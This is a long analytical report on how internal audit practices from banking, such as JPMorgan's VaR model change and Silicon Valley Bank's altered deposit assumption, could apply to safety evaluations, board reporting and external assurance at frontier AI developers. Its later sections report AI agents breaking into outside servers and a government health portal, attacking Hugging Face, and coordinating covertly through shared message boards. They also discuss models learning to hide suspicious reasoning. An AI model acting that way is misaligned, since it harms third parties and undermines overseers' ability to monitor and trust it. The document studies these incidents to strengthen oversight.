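Large banks offer the closest working precedent for auditing an AI developer's safety tests. They use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan, value complicated securities and estimate how much a trading desk could lose. Errors in these models are hard to see, because a wrong estimate looks just like a right one. Since 2011, US regulators have therefore expected one group to build a bank's models, another to check them and internal auditors to assess whether the checking is done well.

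### Three jobs that banks keep apart

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly described this arrangement in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted the guidance in 2017, and its version (FDIC, 2024) contains the same rules. They concern model risk, the danger that a bank will make bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff use it for something it doesn't suit.

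The business unit that uses a model is responsible for its risks and must tell the validators about new or changed models. Validators test whether the reasoning behind a model is sound, monitor the model in use and compare its estimates with what later happens. They also look at overrides, when staff overrule the model. If loan officers often overrule a credit model and are usually right, the model probably needs revising. Risk-control staff can restrict the use of a model.

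Internal auditors do not repeat the validation. A validator asks whether a credit model predicts defaults accurately, and an auditor asks whether the validator examined it in time, understood it and could have stopped the bank from using it. The regulators wanted auditors to check:

- whether the bank's list of models is accurate and complete, including models in development and recently retired ones
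- whether validators are objective, competent and senior enough, and have good reasons to report flaws
- whether validators finish on time, and what restrictions apply to a model with a weak validation
- how the bank sets limits on the use of each model and monitors them
- whether staff follow a documented procedure when they change a model
- whether model owners and risk-control staff document and report risks as the bank's policy requires

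The auditors report their findings to the board or a body it has chosen. Auditors who have validated models may not assess the overall framework.

A bank must list a variation of a model separately if the variation needs its own validation. That depends on whether the change could affect the test results, whatever the product team calls it. This rule would have helped the hypothetical AI developer whose product team treated two retrained models as mere updates.

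Regulators also expect auditors to look beyond single models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing Supplemental Policy Statement*, auditors should spend extra time on the riskiest activities, look for weaknesses that recur across the bank and challenge management to fix inadequate policies. For example, late validations in several departments, rather than just one, suggest that the bank has too few validators.

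### JPMorgan changes its risk model

Within about a year of the 2011 guidance, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested its surplus deposits, had built a position so large that other traders nicknamed the trader responsible the "London Whale".

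The bank limited the CIO's risk partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in twenty. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2013) reports that the CIO's trades pushed its VaR above the limits in the first quarter of 2012. During the same period, the bank introduced a new VaR model that produced much lower figures, but kept the limits it had set under the old model. The CIO could then take more risk without exceeding its VaR limits. It then breached other limits, and the bank's control groups did not intervene effectively.

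A US Senate subcommittee investigated the loss and reported in 2013 that switching models had cut the CIO's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. JPMorgan's own task force found that part of the reduction came from a spreadsheet error. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives the correct result of 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The error made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

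The CIO's measured risk had halved although the CIO had not sold half its positions. That drop needed an explanation whether or not anyone had found the spreadsheet error. An auditor with no knowledge of derivatives could have asked what had changed, who had approved the change and whether the old limits still made sense.

According to the Senate subcommittee, JPMorgan's internal auditors rated the market-risk and valuation practices of the CIO's London unit as needing improvement in a report of 30 March 2012. They also noted that several models had not been through the bank's independent review. The report came one day before the end of the quarter in which the CIO greatly enlarged its position. The regulators' published findings do not mention any earlier audit of the model change or of the decision to keep the old limits.

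The OCC concluded that internal audit of this trading was "not effective" and that controls over some of the bank's risk models were inadequate. American Banker's *Are Regulatory Orders Against JPMorgan Just a Slap on the Wrist* quotes the Federal Reserve's findings on the auditors' assessment of the CIO's controls, the oversight of model validation and senior management's failure to properly report problems to the board. Regulators reached these conclusions after the loss, when the warning signs were easier to recognise, and JPMorgan neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings. But the order of events is strong evidence that the bank failed to reconsider the limits when it changed how it measured risk.

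The OCC ordered JPMorgan to make sure its auditors had the knowledge, resources and support from the board and senior management to judge whether the trading followed bank policy. The bank also had to have its price-checking spreadsheets tested by someone who had neither built nor used them. In a parallel order, the Federal Reserve (2013) required the bank to improve internal audit, and in September the OCC (2013) announced a penalty of $300 million.

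### Silicon Valley Bank changes an assumption

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew about $40 billion. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of the failure and of its own supervision of the bank.

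The bank used a model to estimate how much a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of its assets minus the value of its deposits. The result depends on how long depositors leave their money in the bank. If they stay for years at low interest, the value of those deposits also falls when rates rise, offsetting part of the loss on the bonds. But most depositors could withdraw their money at any time, so the bank had to estimate how long they would stay.

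A hypothetical bank illustrates how much this estimate matters. It has $200 billion in assets and $180 billion in deposits, which leaves $20 billion in equity. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, its assets lose 4% of their value, or $8 billion.

| Assumption about deposits | Fall in value of deposits | Net loss | Share of the bank's $20 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They stay about one year | $1.8 billion | $6.2 billion | 31% |
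| They stay about three years | $5.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 13% |

With a limit of 25%, the bank breaches it under the first assumption and complies under the second, while holding exactly the same bonds.

Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022, when its model showed a breach of its limits. Relying on a consultant's study and its own analysis, the bank assumed that deposits would stay longer, which reduced the measured risk but not the actual risk. The Federal Reserve's reviewers considered the change poorly supported. The bank had little historical data, its deposits had grown very quickly, its customers were unusual, and rising interest rates tend to make depositors leave sooner.

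In May 2022, ten months before the bank failed, supervisors told it to immediately correct weaknesses in its board's effectiveness, its risk-management programme and its internal audit. They were slower to see the danger in its bonds, and still rated its management of interest-rate risk as satisfactory.

The case is weaker evidence about internal audit than JPMorgan's. Better auditors might have told the directors that the new assumption had made a breach disappear, but the directors would still have had to sell bonds at a loss or find another way to reduce the risk. The bank also failed because so many customers left at once, and a sound interest-rate model would not have predicted the day they left.

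Both banks kept a limit and changed the way they measured compliance with it. A better model can also produce a lower figure, so auditors can't treat every reduction as suspicious. But they can insist that the board see the old and new figures side by side whenever a change in method turns a breach into compliance. Regulators had already asked for something similar in 2011, when they told banks to compare the original and adjusted versions of a model with actual results, make adjustments cautiously, and have someone independent review them.

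### What the 2026 revision changed

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued jointly, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance cuts the part on internal audit from three paragraphs to two sentences. Where a bank includes internal audit in its management of model risk, auditors would generally judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the related policies, without repeating development or validation. The guidance therefore keeps the division of labour but drops the list of checks, and its wording leaves room for banks that don't involve internal audit at all. The regulators also now give more weight to how rigorous a validation is than to where the validators sit in the organisation.

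The definition of a model has become narrower. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets, and software that follows fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it rested on statistics, even though staff ran it through spreadsheets. Some simpler spreadsheets, such as those for comparing prices, might not count. An auditor would therefore have reason to check what a bank has left off its list of models as well as what is on it.

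The revised guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published the same day as the guidance, also withdrew the agency's handbook for examiners on the subject.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them new and rapidly changing. Banks must decide for themselves what controls these systems need. The regulators said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. Anyone arguing that AI developers should copy the banks therefore can't claim that US bank regulators already apply this approach to the kind of AI the developers build. The older guidance still gives AI developers a useful list of audit questions, which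 their boards could adopt without waiting for a regulator.

### Which part of an AI developer resembles a bank model?

In dangerous-capability testing, the evaluation is a better counterpart to a bank's model than the AI model is. A VaR model estimates the danger in a trading portfolio, and an evaluation estimates the danger in an AI model. Executives compare each estimate with a limit to decide whether to go ahead. The AI model's counterpart is the portfolio, since both are what executives are trying to control.

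| Element | At a bank | At an AI developer | What internal auditors could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | A method of estimating losses, such as VaR | An evaluation, including its tasks, tools, prompts and scoring | Whether staff record its assumptions and known flaws |
| Limit | The highest VaR allowed | The capability threshold in the safety framework | Whether anyone reconsidered the threshold when the evaluation changed |
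| Validation | Independent staff test the theory, data and code | People who did not build the evaluation test whether it draws out what the AI model can do | Whether they could stop the company from relying on it |
| Inventory | A list of models and variants, with dates of validation | A list of evaluations and versions, with the AI models each one covered | Whether every result in a release decision comes from a listed evaluation |
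| Overrides | Staff set aside the model's estimate | Staff dismiss a high score as an error | How often this happens, and whether they were right |
| Outcome testing | Staff compare forecasts with later losses | Staff compare estimates made before release with what users and attackers later achieve | Whether staff wrote down a prediction that could turn out wrong |

The mapping shows that a list of released AI models is not enough. A developer may test a new model with an old evaluation that nobody has validated for models able to browse the web or work for hours. Banks face the same problem when they extend a model to a new product, and the 2011 guidance called for them to verify that the extension was valid.

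The JPMorgan mistake could also happen in an AI safety test. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A new model solves 56%. The evaluation team then replaces several tasks it considers flawed, and the same model solves 41% of the new set. The developer keeps the threshold at 50% and releases the model with ordinary safeguards.

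The team may be right about the flawed tasks, since some benchmarks contain answers that a model can find by accident. But if the replacement tasks are harder, 41% on the new set could represent the same ability as 56% on the old one. Internal auditors can check whether the team ran both sets on several models, whether someone with no stake in the launch reviewed the change, and whether the directors saw both scores, all without deciding which set is better. They can also check whether the team replaces flawed tasks equally often when the flaws make a model look safer.

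### Where the comparison fails

Banks can test many of their models by comparing predictions with what happened, which validators call back-testing. For example, a VaR estimate may be meant to hold on 99% of days. If the model is correct, losses will exceed the estimate on average on about 2.5 of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. The chance of ten or more such days is less than one in 3,000, so a bank that counts ten has good reason to distrust the model.

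Back-testing can catch a large error quickly. If losses follow a normal distribution and an error halves the VaR estimate, losses would exceed the estimate on about 12% of days, or about 30 times a year. In a month of 20 trading days, the bank could expect two or three excesses. With a correct model, two or more would occur in fewer than one month in fifty.

An AI developer can't test its most important estimates this way. If it concludes that a model would not help an amateur make a biological weapon, a year without an attack hardly supports the conclusion, since few people would have tried. An attack would be strong evidence against the conclusion, but it would come too late. Banks have a milder version of this problem with models that forecast many years ahead. The 2011 guidance called for early-warning measures soon after a model came into use, but not as substitutes for later back-testing.

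An AI developer could do something similar by having its evaluators write down predictions before each release. They might predict that skilled outsiders will need at least 40 hours to get around a filter, or that a partner with better tools will not raise the model's score by more than five points. Internal auditors could compare these predictions with the results over several releases and report to the board how often the evaluators had been too optimistic. This would be some evidence of how good the evaluators' judgement is, although being right about filters does not prove that they are right about weapons.

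Examiners also routinely grade banks' internal auditors, but no equivalent authority does this for AI developers. The FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), which predates the revision, instructs examiners to begin by reading a bank's earlier examination reports and its internal and external audit reports. Executives who pressure an auditor to soften a finding therefore have to consider that a regulator may read the report and the papers behind it. Regulators can also order changes and impose penalties, as they did at JPMorgan. At an AI developer, the chief audit executive would depend almost entirely on the directors for support against such pressure. Examiners do not guarantee that problems are fixed in time, however. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors identified the weakness in its internal audit, but the bank failed before it had fixed everything.

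The remaining difference is that the professions working on bank models have more agreed standards. Banks have used measures such as VaR for decades, and validators learn established ways to test them. The IIA also publishes a practice guide, *Auditing Model Risk Management*. AI developers, by contrast, set their own criteria. A bank auditor can often say that a validation fell short of normal practice, while an auditor at an AI developer may only be able to say that it fell short of what the company promised.

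These differences matter least for the software that AI developers use to filter requests and monitor agents. A filter classifies many thousands of requests a day, and reviewers can label a random sample the next day to estimate its error rate. They can also test a new version against the old one on the same requests before switching. A developer could apply the banks' full arrangement here, with one team building the filter, another validating it and internal auditors checking the validators. If the new version blocks half as many requests, the auditors should ask whether users are sending fewer dangerous requests or the filter is missing more of them.

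## How could internal audit check what the board is told about safety?

A company can test its models carefully and still leave its directors badly informed, because executives choose which results go into the board papers and how to describe them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members sit on the board, can delay a model's launch, but company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, according to Peters, a reporter at The Verge. Any such committee, including the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board, can weigh only the evidence it receives.

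For example, Schuett imagines directors who think their company's safety framework is effective because they don't know that the company hasn't implemented parts of it. They could believe this even if everything they had read about the framework were true.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The company decided to rehire him four days later. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund (Fortune, 2024). She also alleged that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors could hardly know how well those processes worked (Engadget,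 *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*).

Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry or letting him respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the report (OODA Loop, 2024).

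WilmerHale's published summary explains why the directors acted but contains no finding on whether they had received accurate information, so it conflicts less than it seems to with Toner's allegation that they had not. Her claim about the safety processes remains one participant's account, which OpenAI has disputed in general terms.

Schuett's doubt about what internal audit would have changed still applies. Of Toner's three examples, auditors could most easily have checked the description of the safety processes, by comparing what executives told the board with what staff did. A register of directors' financial interests might have revealed the fund. Auditors could have warned the board about ChatGPT's launch only if they had known about it and the board had asked to hear about new products. These measures might not have restored trust between the directors and Altman.

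### Tracing statements to their evidence

Financial auditors trace entries in a company's accounts back to invoices and contracts. Internal auditors could check statements about safety in the same way. The developer and figures in the following example are invented.

The auditors collect everything the directors received about safety in the past year, including quarterly reports, release briefings and minutes recording what executives told the board. They set aside statements that nobody could check, such as "we take safety seriously", which leaves 120 statements. The directors relied on 15 of these when they approved a release or a change to the safety framework, so the auditors examine all 15. They also examine 25 drawn at random from the other 105. If ten of the 105 lacked support, the sample would have a 94% chance of including at least one of them.

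For each safety statement made to the board, the auditors ask its author for the evidence and inspect it themselves. They may find that the evidence supports the statement, supports only a weaker version, contradicts the statement or does not exist. A well-supported statement can still mislead, so the auditors also look for facts that the directors needed and did not get.

| Statement to the board | Evidence to inspect | What the paper may have left out |
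| --- | --- | --- |
| "Safeguards were adequate" | The tests, and the criterion for "adequate" | Attacks that succeeded, objections from the testers |
| "The model is below the threshold" | Scores, model version, limits on the test | A recent change to the test |
| "There were no serious incidents" | The incident register and the definition of "serious" | Events that staff rated lower, never recorded or had not yet discovered |
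| "Outside experts reviewed the model" | The experts' contract and full report | Material the experts could not see, advice the company rejected |

To find omissions, the auditors have to start outside the board papers. They list the year's incidents, overruled objections and critical reports from evaluators, and check which reached the directors. This works only if the board has specified what it wants to be told. Otherwise an executive can answer that an event seemed too minor to report, and may sincerely think so. OpenAI had offered developers a model similar to the one behind ChatGPT for months before it launched ChatGPT, so its managers could have regarded the launch as routine.

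### One statement, worked through

In its report for April to June, the invented developer says that "there were no serious incidents this quarter". The company's incident procedure defines "serious" as involving harm to customers or the loss of personal data. None of the 46 incidents in the register for that quarter is rated serious, so the statement matches its source.

The auditors then ask a qualified person from another team to rate the 46 incidents again with the dangers in the safety framework in mind, without showing her the original ratings. She rates two as serious. In one, an agent doing research got into another organisation's server and read internal files. The incident team had rated this low because the files held no personal data.

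Next, the auditors search security alerts, engineers' chat channels and complaints from outsiders for events missing from the register. They find that in May, engineers noticed agents in separate tests leaving messages for one another on a shared service. The engineers thought this was a fault and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages.

OpenAI seems to have missed a similar sign. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company, an OpenAI team noticed agents from different tests communicating on an improvised message board as early as May 2026, but did not understand what it meant. OpenAI later wiped the board when it rebuilt the service after a crash, and agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

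The auditors also ask how thoroughly the company had searched for incidents. When the staff wrote the quarterly report, they had searched only a tenth of the agents' logs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI took months to discover two incidents it rated "critical". A manager who wrote a board paper during those months could honestly have reported no critical incidents.

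Finally, the auditors compare the report with its drafts. The risk team's draft mentioned an investigation that was still open, and the company's chief lawyer took the sentence out until the facts were clear. That may have been reasonable, but it left the directors with no hint that something was wrong.

The evidence supports a weaker statement: "Staff rated none of the 46 recorded incidents as serious. They have searched a tenth of the agents' logs, and one investigation is still open." The board should also expect a correction when later discoveries overturn an earlier report. The IIA's Standard 11.4 already requires auditors to promptly correct a significant error or omission in their own reports, according to PEMPAL (2026), a network of public finance officials.

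Suppose that 36 of the 40 statements are accurate, and that three of the four failures concern incidents. A grade of "90% accurate" would hide that pattern. The CAE could instead tell the directors that they can rely on the reported test scores, but shouldn't take a lack of reported incidents as evidence that none occurred. This opinion would cover only the accuracy of the reporting, since a company can accurately report that its safeguards are weak.

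An annual audit of this kind would come too late for most release decisions. Before a major release, the auditors could trace the five or six most important claims in the briefing and tell the directors which ones have evidence behind them. They would not recommend for or against the release.

### When executives decide to live with a risk

Board papers may omit a danger because executives know about it and have decided to accept it. The 2017 version of the IIA's *Standard 2600* requires a chief audit executive (CAE) who thinks executives have accepted a risk that "may be unacceptable" to the company to raise it with senior management first, then take it to the board if the CAE decides that the discussion has not resolved the matter. The CAE is not responsible for resolving the risk. According to PEMPAL's summary, the current version, Standard 11.5, requires the CAE to inform the board when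 the accepted risk exceeds the organisation's risk tolerance.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a decision the rule could apply to. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. A CAE who learned of the exchange would have had to ask the executives whether they had accepted the risk, and tell the board if their answer was unconvincing.

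The rule has gaps that matter at an AI developer. A safety framework sets thresholds for a model's capabilities, but the company may never have decided how much unmonitored testing it will tolerate. Executives could then argue that nothing had exceeded the company's tolerance. The older phrase, "may be unacceptable", leaves more to the CAE's judgement, and a developer could put it in the audit charter. The older text also sets no deadline for the discussion with management, so the discussion could continue past the release. A charter could limit it to five working days, or less if the release comes sooner.

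Once informed, the board may accept the risk too. The rule ensures only that the directors decide knowingly and that the minutes record this.

### How fast does bad news travel?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending in an internal test. It read non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The dates below come from documents released by the Australian government and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

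| Australian date, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
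| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June, the date in the United States. OpenAI said it spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company should have told those affected much sooner and had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

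Published accounts do not establish when OpenAI's directors learned of the breach, or whether they knew before the Australian government did. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company failed to inform its board or the board knew and accepted the delay. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked a similar question about other incidents on 9 September, when it asked OpenAI when the company had learned that its agents might be coordinating through outside websites. Internal auditors could answer such questions from timestamps.

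Auditors would measure the two long gaps separately. The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach were a delay in detection, which only better monitoring can shorten. The 29 days that followed were a delay in escalation. For a sample of incidents, auditors could note when someone first recorded the event, when an executive first heard, when a director first heard and when the company first told an affected outsider. The board could require staff to tell the chair of its safety committee within, say, 72 hours of the first record and to mark any unconfirmed facts.

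Severity ratings can defeat a rule like this. Services Australia rated the breach "low" impact, which makes sense on a scale that measures lost data. But when an agent gets around the blocks on a government system, that shows something important about it, whatever the files contain. If only "high" incidents go to the board, directors may miss the early ones that would have taught them most. Sending them everything would be little better, since a director who gets twenty provisional alerts a week will soon stop reading them.

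OpenAI's framework for reporting such cases, published on 16 September, puts those that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware. A public report can reasonably wait while the victim fixes the weakness, but that is no reason to delay telling directors.

### Concerns that start with staff

Employees may know about a problem long before it appears in any register. After the 2023 crisis, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, but someone independent of the people involved still has to investigate the concerns it collects. Schuett proposes that internal auditors receive such reports, in which case they could also advise the employee on other steps.

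In 2023, the concerns reached OpenAI's directors without any such investigation. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote that senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying", according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Toner said that some of those executives later played down what they had told the directors. Auditors could have checked specific accusations against records before anyone acted on them. That would have protected Altman from false accusations and strengthened the board's position if the accusations were true.

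Confidentiality is hard to protect. If an engineer on a team of six reports a skipped test and an audit of that test begins a week later, the manager can guess who spoke. Unless the danger is urgent, the auditors could wait for an audit already planned and check the skipped test along with several others. Employees may also hesitate to use any internal channel after OpenAI dismissed researchers in October 2026, whatever the merits of that case (Information Age, *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data*, 2026).

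Receiving complaints could also make the auditors' other work harder, because an engineer who sees them as investigators will be more careful about what she says during a walkthrough. Some companies might therefore prefer to have a separate office take reports. Internal audit would then check how long that office takes to respond, who makes the decisions, and whether the person who raised the concern later suffered for it.

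### What if the board would rather not know?

An audit opinion on the board's information is useful only to directors who want it. A director who has read that the incident reports are unreliable cannot claim ignorance after an accident, and may have to confront a chief executive whom investors and staff support. Several of the directors who confronted such a chief executive at OpenAI lost their seats. Sharma proposes that, before approving a launch, boards ask the chief financial officer to estimate the cost of a 90-day delay. Directors who have prepared for a delay have less reason to avoid evidence that might require one.

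Outsiders can rarely tell whether a board uses what it learns. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (Fortune (2025)). Auditors could at least record each warning they give the directors and what the directors do about it, and show that record to the outside assessor who reviews the audit function.

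Audits could also narrow what directors think about. Auditors can check whether the company ran twelve tests, but they have no records to verify a prediction that the next model will be much harder to control. Executives who know that their statements will be traced may report only what they can document, and leave out warnings such as "we are worried about this model, though we can't prove anything". Auditors could exempt opinions from tracing if they are labelled as opinions. Directors would still need to ask researchers directly what worries them that no test has measured.

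## How would it fit with external auditors, embedded evaluators and government institutes?

A new head of internal audit at a frontier AI developer in late 2026 would find outsiders already checking the company's safety work. Non-profits review its risk reports, evaluators may be working in its offices, and a government institute may test its models before release. Many of them want the same records from the same few researchers. They could save those researchers a lot of time by using each other's results instead of repeating the work. Auditors call this reliance, and financial auditing has detailed rules on when it is justified.

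### When can one auditor rely on another?

IIA Standard 9.5 requires a CAE to coordinate with the company's other internal and external assurance providers and to consider relying on their work. If coordination fails, the CAE must raise this with senior management and, if necessary, the board. A CAE who relies on someone else's work must document the reasons and remains responsible for the conclusion. So a CAE couldn't approve a dangerous-capability test just because METR had tested the model. The CAE would have to find out which version METR tested, what METR was allowed to see and whether its staff had the right skills.

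Outside auditors can rely on internal auditors too. Under the PCAOB's AS 2605, financial auditors should assess the internal auditors' competence, including their training, experience, supervision and working papers. They should also assess objectivity, including the seniority of the executive to whom the chief audit executive (CAE) reports, whether the CAE has direct access to the board, and whether the board oversees decisions about the CAE's job. If a developer's CAE depends on the executives they audit, an outside auditor will trust internal audit less and repeat more of its work at the company's expense, which gives the board a practical reason to protect the CAE.

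The outside auditor also has to test the internal auditors' work by examining some of the same cases, or similar ones, and comparing the results. Suppose internal auditors have judged 300 alerts from a monitor that watches AI agents, and an outside auditor judges 20 of them again, chosen at random. If the internal auditors got one in ten wrong, the 20 alerts have an 89% chance of including at least one of those mistakes.

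International Standard on Auditing 610 (ISA 610), which external auditors follow in many countries outside the United States, requires them to re-perform some of any internal audit work they use. It also forbids them to use work from a unit that lacks competence, sufficient independence or a systematic method with quality control. The last condition would rule out many in-house research teams, however expert.

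Under both standards, the outside auditor has to do more of the work personally as the risk rises and the question depends more on judgement. At an AI developer, an outsider could rely heavily on internal auditors to check that the fingerprints of tested and released models match, or to list every model users can access. The outsider should personally decide whether evaluators tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, because competent people could disagree and the consequences of a mistake are severe.

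ISA 610 also describes direct assistance, in which internal auditors carry out procedures under the outside auditor's instructions. The company must first agree in writing not to interfere. At an AI developer, this could help an evaluator who isn't allowed to see the raw records of a training run. The evaluator could write the searches, have an internal auditor run them, and then repeat a few in a secure room. The UK bans direct assistance in financial audits over concerns about independence, so an evaluator who used it should say so in the published report.

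### What METR could not check at Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage, meaning act on their own, against people's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered the risk very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reached much the same conclusion after more than two months of questions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, and some internal test data, and revised the report in response to METR. An earlier version of METR's review raised 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version raises nine minor and three significant ones.

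METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its review would rely on. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, who did not substantially contradict the company. That is some evidence against deliberate deception, but one person can know about only a small part of a training process.

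METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure of how much computation went into a model after allowing for better algorithms. These estimates supported the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. An internal auditor could have recalculated them from the training records. METR could then have assessed the auditor's competence and independence, and watched the auditor repeat one calculation.

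Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Outside review succeeded here, and the case also shows that a company can give a wrong answer without anyone intending to mislead. Internal auditors could check such answers before the company sends them.

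Several reviewers can agree and still be wrong if they all rely on the same document. Suppose, using invented figures, that three reviewers each have an 80% chance of noticing a flaw that is visible in the evidence they examine. If each checks the original records independently, all three will miss the flaw less than 1% of the time. But if all three rely on a company summary that omits the flaw 30% of the time, they will all miss it 31% of the time. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same summary would make almost no difference. If one of the three checks the original records instead, the figure falls to about 7%.

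Directors who receive three favourable reports need to know whether the reports rest on separate evidence or the same evidence. A CAE can show them with an assurance map, a table of the company's main risks and who checks each one. These maps usually show where work is duplicated and which risks nobody checks. At an AI developer, the map should also show who has inspected the original records and who has relied on the company's description.

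The problem recurred in a different form when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That evidence depends on how thoroughly incidents were searched for, so internal auditors could test whether the company's incident register is complete and let METR re-perform part of the test.

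Internal auditors should stay out of negotiations over what outsiders publish. Under its confidentiality agreement with METR, Anthropic reviewed METR's 2025 text before publication but made no changes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. An internal auditor who took part in such a review would be helping management edit an assessment of itself. Internal auditors could still compare the submitted text with the published version and tell the board what had changed.

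### Compliance reviews and levels of assurance

Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance at AI developers extends to governance or to compliance with safety frameworks. Developers mostly commission tests of particular models and obtain general security certificates. Homewood and colleagues (2025) had proposed to fill this gap with third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent outsider assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They discuss who could do the review and when, what the reviewer could see, how to judge compliance, what to publish and how to act on the findings. For each question they offer minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches. They concede that reviews cost money, create security risks and could damage a developer's reputation.

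An internal audit function would reduce the work involved in such a review, because it would already have a list of the framework's requirements, the evidence for each and the exceptions it had found during the year. The outsider could concentrate on the doubtful cases and repeat some of the other checks. But the outsider should write their own interpretation of the framework before reading the internal auditors' version. Internal auditors have to agree criteria with managers, and over several years they may have accepted a lenient reading of "release" or "verified" that an outsider who adopted their criteria would not notice.

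*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues) sets out four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in an audit's findings. It recommends that every frontier developer reach at least the first level, AAL-1, and that the most advanced ones soon aim for AAL-2. Auditors would need secure access to non-public information. An internal audit report could help an outside auditor reach a higher level if the auditor tests it rather than merely quoting it, since a quoted finding still relies on the company's own claims.

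### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for a time, so they can see more than an outsider who receives a model and a questionnaire. Anthropic announced its first on 18 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment, meaning how far models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, but no standards exist for what they may see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

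Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture has other conflicts of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Tom's Guide adds that the two companies have run a joint business group since their partnership of December 2025.

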